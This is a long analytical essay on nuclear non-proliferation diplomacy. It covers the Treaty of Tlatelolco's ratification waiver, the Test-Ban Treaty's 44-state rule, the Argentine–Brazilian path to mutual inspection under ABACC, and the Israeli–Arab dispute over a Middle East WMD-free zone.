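Brazil was the second state to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco but one of the last to be bound by it. A count of ratifications in 1970 would have included Brazil before the treaty bound it, which is presumably why OPANAL's *Status del Tratado de Tlatelolco, sus protocolos adicionales y sus enmiendas* (1996) lists waivers in a separate column. Argentina waited to ratify until it was ready to be bound.

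When Argentina, Brazil and Chile waived the conditions, Cuba had not signed, so the event Brazil had insisted on waiting for still hadn't happened. The main change was in Brazil's relationship with Argentina, since by then the two countries were inspecting each other's nuclear facilities.

Cuba's ratification in 2002 brought the treaty into force for the whole region, 35 years after it opened for signature. Read literally, the third condition would by then have also covered India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In practice, governments have applied it only to the five powers that the NPT recognises.

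### The Carter administration's two-year target

The United States tried to speed this up in 1977. On 8 June, President Carter's wife, Rosalynn, asked Brazil's foreign minister, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, to waive the conditions. According to the *Editorial Note* on the meeting in the State Department's published diplomatic papers, he answered that Brazil would never accept limits on the transfer of technology, but that it "considers itself committed" to the treaty's principles. He said Brazil had kept its conditions to put pressure on the Soviet Union to join Protocol II.

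That month American officials also asked Mexico to help persuade Argentina, Brazil and Cuba to bring the treaty "into full force within two years". They said they did not want to force Argentina or Brazil. The target date would have been mid-1979, but the treaty reached full force 23 years later.

The United States was also an obstacle. It had signed Protocol I only on 26 May 1977, less than two weeks before the meeting in Brasília, and did not ratify it until November 1981. Even if all three Latin American governments had agreed at once, the United States would have missed its own deadline. France did not ratify the same protocol until 1992. Requiring everyone to join allowed legislatures in Washington and Paris, as well as governments in Brasília and Havana, to hold up the treaty.

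Silveira's explanation also looks doubtful in hindsight. The Soviet Union had joined Protocol II by 1982, yet Brazil waited another twelve years. The American ambassador reported in 1977 that Brazilian officials were also motivated by suspicion of Argentina's and Chile's nuclear ambitions. If that was the real obstacle, a Soviet signature could not have removed it.

### The test-ban treaty and its 44 required states

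The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty chose the opposite design in 1996. Article XIV requires 44 states listed in an annex to ratify the treaty before it enters into force. They are the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. If some of them have not ratified three years after the treaty opens for signature, the states that have ratified may hold a conference on how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement.

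More than 170 states have ratified the test-ban treaty, but in 2026 it still lacked nine of the ratifications it needs to take effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. India had objected to the rule from the start because it meant the treaty could not take effect without India, which had already said it would not join.

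The treaty's monitoring network already operates, even though the treaty is not in force. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs more than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, which monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. On-site inspections, which would settle a dispute over a small or ambiguous explosion, cannot start until the treaty enters into force.

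### When a high threshold makes sense

The test-ban rule had some justification. The economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains why states might refuse to be bound until enough others join. The book is mainly about pollution, where each country bears the burden of its own restraint and all of them share the benefit. A minimum-participation rule protects the first states to ratify from bearing that burden alone. It can also deter free-riding, because each state knows the treaty may fail if it stays out.

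An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose that each of ten states loses 4 if it restrains itself, but its restraint gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 3. If the treaty takes effect with five members, each of them gains 5 − 4 = 1. None of the five will leave, because the treaty would then collapse and the state that left would gain nothing. But the other five states gain 5 each without restraining themselves, so they have no reason to join.

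If the treaty requires all ten states, each gains 10 − 4 = 6 and nobody can free-ride. This is the best case for waiting for everyone. But suppose one state would lose 11 through restraint instead of 4. Joining would leave it 1 worse off, so it refuses, and the other nine get nothing. With a threshold of nine, they would have gained 5 each.

Most Latin American states in 1967 were in a different position. They had no weapons programme to give up, so they lost very little by accepting the ban, even if their neighbours stayed out. They also gained the nuclear powers' promise under Protocol II, which covers only the treaty's parties. States like these don't need a minimum number of parties to protect them, so a waiver suits them well.

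A nuclear-armed state gives up more by ending its tests, and how much it gives up depends on whether its rivals also stop, so a test ban can reasonably wait for the main rivals to join. Requiring 44 states to join is harder to defend, because it gives a veto to countries whose testing has little effect on whether the others can safely stop. Barrett's reasoning favours starting with the smallest group that makes restraint worthwhile for its members, although a government may not know which group that is, or may delay by exaggerating how large it must be.

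George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, offer a different reason to start small. They argue that the states most willing to cooperate can reach a more demanding agreement if they begin among themselves and admit others later, because reluctant states would weaken the terms if they helped to found it.

Tlatelolco followed only half of this advice. The willing states could start alone, but only after the reluctant ones had helped to write the text. Mexico and its supporters had in effect conceded Article 18, on peaceful explosions, in return for the membership of Argentina and Brazil, but both countries then stayed out for about 27 years.

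The treaty's terms also changed after it had started with only some states. The original treaty allowed any party that suspected another of cheating to have OPANAL's council arrange a special inspection. In August 1992, before Argentina, Brazil and Chile had joined, OPANAL's members amended the treaty so that only the IAEA could carry one out. This may have been sensible, because the IAEA had the trained inspectors, but it also meant that the latecomers joined on terms their neighbours could enforce less directly.

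### Whether the waiver worked

García Robles thought the treaty had disproved the "myth" that a zone needs all its states from the outset. By August 1982 the treaty had 22 parties. In *La esencia del Tratado de la Proscripción de las Armas Nucleares*, he counted 23 after twenty years and acknowledged that four states were still missing: Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Cuba. Argentina and Brazil had the region's leading nuclear programmes, and Cuba was the only country in the region that had ever hosted nuclear weapons.

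If the treaty's purpose was to stop the states most able to build a bomb, the waiver achieved very little before 1994. Musto notes that Brazil began a secret military nuclear programme in the mid-1970s, when it had already ratified the treaty. The treaty did not oblige Brazil to stop or declare the work. Nor did the benefits of membership persuade Argentina to join. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina accused Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the zone, although Argentina was not a party and Britain's promise not to use such weapons did not cover it.

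The waiver did much more to keep the treaty available. Under Brazil's rule, the ban would have bound nobody until 2002 at the earliest. No agency would have existed to hold meetings and amend the text, and the promise in Protocol II would have protected no one, since the treaty would have had no parties. Instead, Britain ratified that protocol in 1969, the United States in 1971, and China and France in 1974. Some of these states attached interpretations to their promises, and NTI reports that in November 2022 OPANAL was still asking the protocols' parties to review or withdraw their interpretations. But when Argentina and Brazil were ready to accept a ban, while both still rejected the NPT, they could join a working regional treaty they had helped to write.

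The waiver may also have made it easier for Brazil to stay out. Once the treaty was in force without Brazil, its neighbours had less reason to press it to join than if their own ban had depended on its membership. The test-ban treaty is some evidence against this. Its supporters have needed China, India and the United States to ratify for thirty years and have not persuaded them, while Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The comparison is imperfect because those governments already have nuclear arsenals and Brazil had none. But it suggests that making a treaty wait for a reluctant state is more likely to let that state block the treaty than to persuade it to join.

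## How Argentina and Brazil inspected each other before accepting full-scope safeguards

By 1994 Argentina and Brazil had full-scope safeguards on all their nuclear material, after refusing them for more than twenty years. Both had declined to sign the NPT in 1968 because it gave lasting privileges to the five states that already had nuclear weapons. Technology they bought abroad came with item-specific safeguards, but in the late 1970s each country also began nuclear work at home that no foreign inspector could see. They moved to full inspection through a series of bilateral steps, and for most of that time neither promised to join the NPT.

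### A dam before a nuclear agreement

The first obstacle was Argentina's objection, from 1967, to a plan by Brazil and Paraguay to build a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, on the Paraná River a few kilometres upstream from the Argentine border. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) records how seven former Argentine and Brazilian officials remembered this period. Scholars questioned them for three days in Rio de Janeiro in 2012 with declassified documents at hand, a method called critical oral history. One of the Brazilians, Luiz Felipe Lampreia, recalled that his country's armed forces had considered a war with Argentina the most likely one they would face.

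The dispute over the Itaipu dam, on the Paraná River, helped to block a nuclear agreement that officials in both countries wanted. Between 1967 and 1979 they tried four times to draft one, three times on Brazil's initiative and once on Argentina's. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, said that nuclear talks would advance only after the two countries had resolved the dispute. When Brazil proposed nuclear cooperation again in August 1979, Argentina also said that Itaipu had to be settled first.

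Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over Brazil's plans for a dam in October 1979, while generals still ruled both countries. Argentina accepted the plans, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a signatory to the treaty governing the use of the river. In May 1980 João Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935, and the two governments signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy.

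The 1980 agreement covered joint research and exchanges of experts. It required little of either country and revealed little, because it gave neither a right to inspect the other. When they signed it, both governments were concealing uranium enrichment work, the part of their programmes that would most have worried a neighbour. Argentina had authorised a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in 1978, and Brazil had begun secret enrichment research in 1979.

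### Two secret enrichment programmes

Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a low level can fuel a reactor, and much of the same equipment can enrich it to the high level needed for a bomb. In November 1983, weeks before handing power to an elected government, Argentina's military junta announced that it had mastered enrichment.

Argentina told Brazil about its uranium enrichment at Pilcaniyeu before it told the public, in a personal letter to Figueiredo. The letter soon reached the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. Figueiredo sent his congratulations. According to Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who then worked for Brazil's National Security Council, the news was a surprise, but a diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires looked into the plant's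 power supply and concluded that it could not run the compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. This finding was better evidence than the letter, which a hostile government could also have sent, and Brazil obtained it without Argentina's help. Brazil's nuclear establishment still stepped up its own enrichment work.

The idea of mutual inspection was already six years old. Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, had visited both capitals in August 1977 to argue that the two countries could calm foreign suspicions by inspecting each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea immediately, but Argentine officials kept returning to it. American diplomats came to think mutual inspection might be enough of a guarantee even if neither country joined the treaty.

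In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, informally proposed a joint declaration renouncing nuclear explosions. Argentina liked the idea, but the Brazilian foreign ministry could not win support from the rest of the government and withdrew it. Argentina's new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed bilateral safeguards in March 1985. Brazil, which was then returning to civilian rule under José Sarney, replied that the matter was sensitive and needed more discussion at home.

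In September 1985 a Brazilian general, Leônidas Gonçalves, said publicly that Brazil should build nuclear weapons, and Argentina's ambassador asked the foreign minister to explain. In October Argentina reported that Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their planned route to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín nonetheless met Sarney at the end of November and asked on arrival to see the Itaipu dam. The request publicly gave up a grievance over the dam, which probably did more to convince Brazilians of Argentina's peaceful intentions than another statement would have.

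At that meeting, on 30 November, the two presidents signed the Foz do Iguaçu declaration. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Argentina and Brazil* (1988) reproduces the text. It committed both countries to purely peaceful nuclear programmes and set up a joint working group under their foreign ministries. Argentina had wanted the text to mention "bilateral safeguards", but Brazil had refused. The declaration did not open any plants to inspection, but it gave Argentina a regular meeting at which to raise bilateral safeguards again.

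In August 1986, *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. Brazil gave Argentina an unofficial paper saying that the shafts would store nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, recalled that his side did not ask for more because relations were going so well. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, calls Cachimbo a nuclear test facility and says that Brazil denied this until 1990. If he is right, Argentina did not challenge a false explanation because it valued the relationship. This turned out well, but doing the same would be a serious mistake for a government whose neighbour really was building a bomb.

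### The presidential visits and their dates

The next steps involved the plants themselves. Three presidential visits took place within seventeen months, each ending in a joint declaration:

| Date | Visitor | Site | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | Sarney | Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant, Argentina | Viedma |
| 8 April 1988 | Alfonsín | Aramar enrichment plant, Brazil | Iperó |
| 29 November 1988 | Sarney | Ezeiza reprocessing plant, Argentina | Ezeiza |

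Published accounts give different dates for the Aramar visit, but the declaration that the presidents signed on the occasion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Déclaration conjointe sur la politique nucléaire dite Déclaration d'Iperé* (1988), is dated 8 April 1988. Americas Quarterly (2015) puts the visit in 1986. One chapter of the oral history also has Alfonsín touring a Brazilian enrichment plant in 1986, but at Resende, while the book's introduction and chronology give April 1988. A Wilson Center page gives April 1998, which must be a misprint, since both presidents had left office by then.

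The order of events also supports dating Alfonsín's trip to 1988. Brazil did not announce that it could enrich uranium until September 1987, and the trip returned Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu. Argentina led the process, and Brazil, the more cautious government, opened its secret plant nine months later. If Alfonsín's trip had taken place in 1986, Brazil would have gone first.

Sarney also told Argentina before announcing Brazil's success with enrichment, as Argentina had done for Brazil in 1983. He sent an ambassador, Rubens Ricupero, to give Alfonsín a letter with the news. Ricupero later said the announcement made further agreement easier because it was "as if we had tied the game". While Argentina was ahead, Brazil's nuclear officials had resisted any arrangement that might have kept Brazil behind.

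Sarney took a delegation from Brazil's nuclear energy commission with him to Pilcaniyeu, so people who knew what to look for saw the plant. But a tour is much weaker than an inspection, because the host chooses the day and the route, and nobody measures the uranium. The tour probably mattered mainly for what followed. Rex Nazareth, the head of the Brazilian commission, had foreseen this and advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín in return, because he expected one visit to create pressure for more openness. At Iperó the presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee that met every 120 days, and technical staff began visiting each other's installations.

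### From declarations to inspectors

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989 and Fernando Collor became president of Brazil in 1990, each after defeating the governing party's candidate. Nuclear cooperation then sped up, although some foreign observers had expected it to suffer. In September 1990 Collor held a public ceremony at the Cachimbo site, and his science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given the president a 50-page secret document with plans for a nuclear weapons programme.

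Menem and Collor signed a declaration on a common nuclear policy on 28 November 1990 (United Nations, *Déclaration sur la politique nucléaire commune de l'Argentine et du Brésil*, 1990). According to Mallea's *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*, the declaration approved a common system for accounting for nuclear material, called for a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and provided for the amendments that would let both countries put the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force.

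Argentina and Brazil then signed the bilateral agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. They promised not to test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also gave up the peaceful nuclear explosions they had defended since the 1960s, accepting that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a military one. This was a real concession, though perhaps smaller than it would have been in 1967, when hopes for the technology were higher. To check compliance, the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) under the agreement.

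That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA concluded a four-party agreement for full-scope safeguards, which took effect in March 1994. Argentina and Brazil were therefore inspecting each other before full-scope safeguards applied, but not for long, and the two agreements came only five months apart. The 1990 declaration had called for both systems. From 1990 on, the case looks more like the parallel approach than the confidence-first one. Letters, visits and declarations did come first, in the decade before 1990, when neither country had any right to inspect the other.

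After the Treaty of Tlatelolco bound both countries in 1994, Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Mallea notes that by then the NPT's non-proliferation rules added nothing to what they had already accepted. Joining still reversed the political position of governments that had called the NPT discriminatory for thirty years, but they had already made the practical concession under an agreement they negotiated themselves.

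### How the inspections work

ABACC's checks work like other full-scope safeguards, except that it sends Argentine inspectors to plants in Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to plants in Argentina. The inspectors at each plant therefore come from the country with the most reason to worry about it, and they learn how their neighbour's programme works by inspecting it.

If Argentina and Brazil had only inspected each other, each might have overlooked the other's violations in return for the same favour. Both resented outside inspection, and no third country could have ruled out such a deal. The four-party agreement addresses this by bringing in the IAEA, which verifies the common system's findings and takes its own measurements instead of relying solely on ABACC. A government that wanted to divert material would have to deceive both its rival's inspectors and the IAEA's, or persuade its rival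 to help it deceive the IAEA.

When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende in 2004, it would not let inspectors see the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and said it was protecting industrial secrets. Spektor reports that the IAEA remained critical of this. By 2015 both countries had also refused the additional protocol, which allows more intrusive inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, had agreed in 2011 to treat the four-party agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol when members sell enrichment technology. The inspection system that first opened Argentina's and Brazil's plants has thus also helped both countries decline the protocol.

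Argentina has another reason to protect ABACC, since some Argentines fear that the additional protocol would make the agency redundant and take away their only view of Brazil's programme. In 2009, eighteen years after ABACC was created, Argentine officials were still considering what they would do if Brazil left the agency or sought nuclear weapons, according to an American diplomatic cable that Spektor quotes. They thought this unlikely, but said Argentina would respond by demonstrating advanced peaceful technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, without building a bomb. Spektor concludes that the arrangements have managed mistrust between the two countries without removing it.

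### Why the two governments did it

The participants themselves prefer to explain the process as confidence-building. Ricupero said that he and his colleagues used the term at the time and looked for new ways to reinforce the process. The sequence of events fits this explanation, since Brazil reciprocated both Argentina's advance notice and its invitation, much as Osgood would have hoped. Pereira (2017), a dissertation on the period from 1979 to 1991, argues that some mistrust remained until after 1988, when civilian officials ended it by creating permanent institutions for cooperation. But Mallea and colleagues broadly agree with the political scientist Jacques Hymans that the nuclear arrangements were "more a symptom than a cause" of growing trust. On their account, trust between leaders and senior officials grew first, partly through the Itaipu settlement, and made inspections possible.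 The inspections then made it harder for later governments to change course.

Generals settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, so the return of civilian rule cannot explain how the cooperation began. It explains more of what followed. Alfonsín wanted to restore Argentina's reputation after the dictatorship and the Falklands War, and to strengthen his authority over an unruly army. Sarney, who had not won a popular election, used the summits to assert himself over the officers who ran much of Brazil's nuclear work. But civilian rule alone may not have been enough. The witnesses in Rio doubted that Tancredo Neves, the civilian who died before taking office in 1985, would have moved as far or as fast as Sarney, because he was more suspicious of Argentina.

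Throughout the 1980s, both countries had high inflation and heavy debts, and their finance ministries saw the nuclear programmes as an expense that also frightened off foreign investors. Menem and Collor both won office on promises to control inflation. These economic pressures probably help to explain why the last steps came so quickly after 1989. They explain the form of those steps less well, since a government can save money by cutting a programme without inviting its neighbour to inspect what is left. Spektor argues that leaders could not simply close the programmes, so they looked for ways to make them less likely to attract sanctions.

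Foreign export controls had the most complicated effect. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries began to demand more from their customers. Canada revised its contracts for Argentina's second power reactor. A 1978 American law required buyers of nuclear technology to accept full-scope safeguards, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor Argentina was building in Peru. It also pressed West Germany to withhold sensitive technology from Brazil. These were pure participation-first policies, which denied all supplies to a country unless it accepted inspection of everything.

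The suppliers' export restrictions drove Argentina and Brazil to develop enrichment in secret, which is the opposite of what the suppliers wanted, and gave the two countries a shared grievance. Spektor finds that Brazil opened up to Argentina so that they could jointly resist pressure to join the wider regime. The pressure continued, and both countries eventually accepted the same inspections that the suppliers had demanded. Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996. A supporter of participation first could fairly argue that the confidence-building would have stopped at presidential tours if the two countries had been able to buy whatever they wanted.

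These explanations are largely compatible because they fit different steps. Export controls gave the two military governments a reason to cooperate, and the dam settlement let them start. The civilian presidents made inspection a serious proposal, and economic trouble helped their successors finish the process. One case can't show how much each factor mattered, or whether the process would have survived if one had been missing.

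### Whether there was an arms race to end

People often describe Argentina and Brazil as rivals that turned back from a nuclear arms race, and many expected such a race at the time. In a September 1982 estimate, American intelligence analysts warned that if Argentina built a nuclear device, Brazil might try to acquire the capability as quickly as possible. Some scholars have since described the relationship as a security dilemma, in which each side developed nuclear technology partly as insurance against the other.

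Mallea and colleagues found instead that Argentina and Brazil never became nuclear rivals, although they were political rivals and planned for a conventional war. Neither came close to enriching uranium on an industrial scale. A few Brazilian officers wanted a bomb but never won the argument. Brazil's navy, which came to dominate the country's nuclear programme, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against weapons. Officials in each country also sympathised with the other's wish for independent technology, since they shared it and faced the same opponents. Argentina's 1983 announcement led Brazil to compete over technology, but Brazil still did not treat Argentina as a nuclear threat.

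This finding warrants caution because it rests partly on the memories of retired diplomats. The editors say their greatest difficulty was that witnesses tended to make cooperation sound smoother than it was. They countered this with documents and follow-up questions, but some of the record suggests more alarm than the witnesses described. Intelligence services in both countries reported that a nuclear spiral was possible. At a workshop in Israel in 1996, nobody challenged the claim that the Cachimbo shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists on both sides, whereas the witnesses in Rio remembered only bewilderment. The overflights of Pilcaniyeu and the plans that Collor received are also hard to reconcile with complete calm.

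Still, the main finding seems sound, because it doesn't depend only on what people felt. No evidence has emerged that either government decided to build a bomb, and neither had the plants to make enough material for an arsenal. Since there was no arms race to end, the case is better evidence that CBMs can stop two suspicious neighbours from starting one. The secret plants and the shafts each gave one side a reason to respond with a weapons programme, but neither government did so. Prevention is hard to prove, though, and a government that was never very frightened might have stayed calm without any letters or visits.

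The finding also changes what we can learn from the case about costly signals. Opening a secret plant is a strong signal if the owner might be hiding a bomb. If neither country was hiding one, both could open their plants and lose little more than technical secrets and the freedom to keep refusing inspectors.

### Conditions that other rivals may lack

ABACC had to confirm that both programmes were peaceful. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, so neither government had to destroy an arsenal or admit to having one. A state that already relies on nuclear weapons for its security would give up far more by letting a neighbour's inspectors in, and it could not use their visits to show that its programme was peaceful.

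Their capabilities were also similar. Argentina led in research and Brazil in industry, and by 1987 both could enrich uranium on a small scale. Each therefore had about as much to reveal and to learn through mutual inspection as the other. When only one country has a large closed programme, that country has to do nearly all the disclosing. Ricupero's remark about a tied game suggests that even a four-year gap between their pilot plants had made Brazil hesitate.

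Argentina and Brazil were the only two countries that mattered, so a single reciprocal bargain was enough. Their shared opposition to the supplier countries also gave even their nationalists a reason to cooperate. Rivals whose outside patrons take opposite sides lack that advantage.

Finally, each recognised the other as a legitimate state. They had embassies in each other's capitals and had long taken turns holding a seat on the IAEA's board. After the Falklands War, Brazil's embassy in London represented Argentina's interests in Britain for more than seven years. Their presidents could visit a disputed dam together because both already accepted the border beside it. The two countries had also settled their worst quarrel before the first nuclear agreement. Mallea and colleagues leave open whether the lessons apply to states that are enemies, not just rivals.

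## The Middle East dispute over whether disarmament or peace comes first

Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons to give up, and each recognised the other as a legitimate state. Neither condition holds in the Middle East, where Israel is the only state believed to have nuclear weapons and several governments do not recognise it. Egypt and its allies have argued with Israel since 1974 over whether Israeli disarmament or regional peace should come first. The region's first arms control talks to include both Israel and a large group of Arab states broke down over this question.

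Much of what follows comes from participants' own accounts. *Narratives of the Middle East WMD-Free Zone* (Sabet, 2023) draws on more than 80 interviews with officials and experts from over 20 states. The interviews were often franker than government statements, but interviewees also tended to remember their own side as the reasonable one.

### The Arab case

None of the Arab or Iranian interviewees thought their government expected Israel to use nuclear weapons in a war. Their complaint was about the arsenal's effect on Israel's use of conventional force. Most believed Israel used that force more freely because its neighbours had to fear escalation, and that it would be more cautious without nuclear weapons.

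The Arab position also assumes that unequal obligations cause insecurity. Every Arab state has joined the NPT, and Israel has not. Sabet's Arab interviewees called this unjust, and some also thought it had encouraged Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran to seek nuclear weapons or keep the option open. If they are right, Israel's exemption helps create the threats that Israel cites to justify it. Safeguards in Israel would then remove a cause of conflict, which is why Arab governments see no need for a peace settlement to come first.

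The evidence for this is mixed. A former senior Iraqi official said that Iraq began its nuclear weapons programme in earnest only after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981. That suggests that Israeli power can provoke its neighbours, but Iraq was reacting to an air raid rather than an unequal treaty. The official said that Saddam Hussein also wanted weapons of mass destruction to help him conquer territory, and an Israeli signature on the NPT would not have changed that.

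Egypt's experience supports a third premise, that Israel does not reciprocate concessions made in advance. During the peace talks of the late 1970s, Egypt proposed an article under which both countries would renounce nuclear weapons and ratify the NPT. Moshe Dayan rejected it on Israel's behalf, and the United States did not push for it. Egypt made peace anyway in 1979 and ratified the NPT alone in 1981, partly because the United States would not sell it reactors otherwise. Opponents within the Egyptian government had warned that ratifying alone would forfeit Egypt's leverage over Israel.

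Egyptian interviewees also said that American officials had promised to encourage Israel to follow, though they disagreed about how firm the promise was. An American who had been at the Camp David negotiations did not entirely rule out that such a promise had been made. Israel did not join. Since the mid-1990s Egypt has generally refused to sign or ratify further agreements on weapons of mass destruction, hoping to regain some of the leverage it lost.

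Few interviewees from other Arab states considered the zone a top priority for their governments. They worried more about armed groups, missiles and drones. Israeli and American interviewees concluded that the issue mattered mainly to Egypt's foreign ministry, which gained prestige from it. Egypt's argument could be correct whatever its motives. But if most Arab governments are not very afraid of Israel's nuclear weapons, removing them would probably do less for peace than Egypt assumes.

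### The Israeli case

Israel believes that uncertainty about its nuclear capability deters enemies that might otherwise try to destroy it. The former Israeli officials and experts whom Sabet interviewed therefore considered it unacceptable for Israel to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state.

They also doubted that their neighbours' promises would last. Some NPT members in the region had broken the treaty, and a revolution could replace a friendly government with a hostile one, as in Iran in 1979. But Egypt's peace treaty with Israel survived the fall of President Hosni Mubarak and the election of a president backed by the Muslim Brotherhood, although one interviewee thought it might not have survived a longer Brotherhood presidency.

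Recognition is a separate issue. When Syria ratified the NPT in 1969, it declared that ratification did not mean recognising Israel or entering into relations with it. Israel called the declaration a "grave obstacle" to a zone. This objection is one of Israel's better arguments, because mutual inspection requires each government to admit the other's officials and deal with them when something goes wrong.

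The interviewees also feared a "slippery slope", where joining talks would lead to pressure on Israel for one concession after another. One recalled Israeli officials asking their Egyptian counterparts what would happen if Israel gave up its alleged nuclear weapons. The Egyptians replied that they would then have to discuss Israel's conventional forces and an "endless" list of other capabilities.

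Under Israel's alternative, the "long corridor", states in the region would first settle their conflicts, including the Arab–Israeli one, and all accept Israel's right to exist. They would then build trust through security cooperation. Israel would discuss arms control only after that, and the zone would be the last step. This is a demanding version of the confidence-first approach, because it requires political settlements as well as CBMs.

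Any important state can lengthen the corridor by refusing to make peace. Brazil's rule for the Latin American zone had the same weakness, since it let Cuba postpone everyone's obligations. Israel has a stronger case for such a rule than Brazil had, because it could lose far more by disarming too early. But Israel's rule also gives individual neighbours little reason to expect a nuclear concession in return for peace. Egypt made peace in 1979 and Jordan in 1994, and Bahrain, Morocco, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates later agreed to normalise relations, but Israel still has not accepted full-scope safeguards.

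Israelis can reply that the main threat has changed. Most interviewees no longer saw an attack by Arab armies as imminent, but all of them named Iran as the main challenge. That is a serious reason to keep a deterrent. It also means that Israel's neighbours could do much of what it once asked of them and still be unable to meet the remaining condition, which depends on Iran's government.

### Iran and the United States

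Iran has supported the zone under both the monarchy and the Islamic Republic. Some of Sabet's Iranian interviewees thought their government would prefer a zone limited to nuclear weapons, because adding chemical and biological weapons drew attention away from Israel. Iran shares the Arab objection to unequal obligations, but its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction strengthen the Israeli case for waiting.

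The United States supports a zone based on "arrangements freely arrived at" by the states of the region. According to Sabet's American interviewees, this means Washington will press Israel to attend talks but will not make it accept a treaty it has not negotiated.

A 1969 understanding between President Richard Nixon and Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir limits this pressure further. According to at least one account, Israeli leaders read it as an American pledge not to press Israel to give up its nuclear capability while it faces threats to its existence. In return, Israel would not declare, test or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The American version commits Washington only to not isolating Israel for staying out of the NPT. On either reading, Israel has faced much less pressure from its main supplier than Argentina and Brazil did from theirs.

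### From a nuclear zone to a wider one

Iran introduced the first resolution on a Middle East nuclear-weapon-free zone at the UN General Assembly in 1974, and Egypt co-sponsored it. The Latin American treaty partly inspired the resolution. Egyptian interviewees said their government mainly wanted to pressure Israel.

Israel replied in 1975 that a zone would be "a desirable further step towards a just and durable peace in the region". This wording is close to the Arab view that disarmament can help to bring peace. Israel's condition then was that all the states of the region negotiate the zone directly with one another, and it offered to attend a conference for that purpose. But most Arab governments refused to negotiate face to face with a state they did not recognise, so this procedural condition required a large political concession from them.

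Israel cited the Latin American zone as a precedent for agreement among all the states concerned. This was a poor example because the willing states had negotiated and started that zone without Cuba.

In October 1980 Israel proposed its own draft resolution, which called for a conference to negotiate a treaty directly. It then withdrew the draft and let the Egyptian text pass without a vote. From 1980 until 2018 the General Assembly adopted its yearly resolution on the zone by consensus, while Israel added statements insisting on direct negotiations. Both sides supported the goal but disagreed about how to begin. In 1986 the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, said that Israel could consider a zone if the conditions were right and it was at peace with all its neighbours.

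In April 1990 Mubarak proposed extending the zone to chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and countries in the region worried that it would use them against Israel. Egypt also wanted to regain the leadership of the Arab world that it had lost by making peace with Israel. The wider scope made a bargain easier to imagine, since Israel's neighbours would also have weapons to give up. A year later, the UN Security Council endorsed the wider zone in the resolution that set Iraq's obligations after the Gulf War.

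In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush proposed limits on ballistic missiles and a freeze on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb. According to one Israeli interviewee, most members of a government committee opposed joining because they feared that one concession would lead to others. A minority favoured joining, partly because they thought the Arab states would probably refuse, which would let Israel look cooperative without having to do anything. If the Arab states suspected such reasoning, they had grounds to doubt even sincere Israeli offers.

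### The arms control working group, 1992 to 1995

The Gulf War and the end of the Cold War gave the United States unusual influence in the region, which it used to bring Israel and its neighbours to a peace conference in Madrid in October 1991. Two sets of negotiations followed. In one, Israel held separate talks with its immediate neighbours and the Palestinians. In the other, a larger group of states met in five working groups on arms control, economic development, the environment, refugees and water.

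The Arms Control and Regional Security working group (ACRS) first met in Washington in May 1992, with the United States and Russia as co-chairs. Twelve Arab states joined the wider talks: Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The Palestinians took part within Jordan's delegation, mainly because Israel insisted on it. The organisers did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya, while Syria and Lebanon chose to stay away.

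ACRS therefore included the state most important to the NPT but not the states that mattered most to Israel. Israel thought their absence should not prevent progress on smaller measures, but it would not discuss disarmament without them. A former senior Jordanian official also questioned leaving out the states that the organisers considered the region's most dangerous proliferators.

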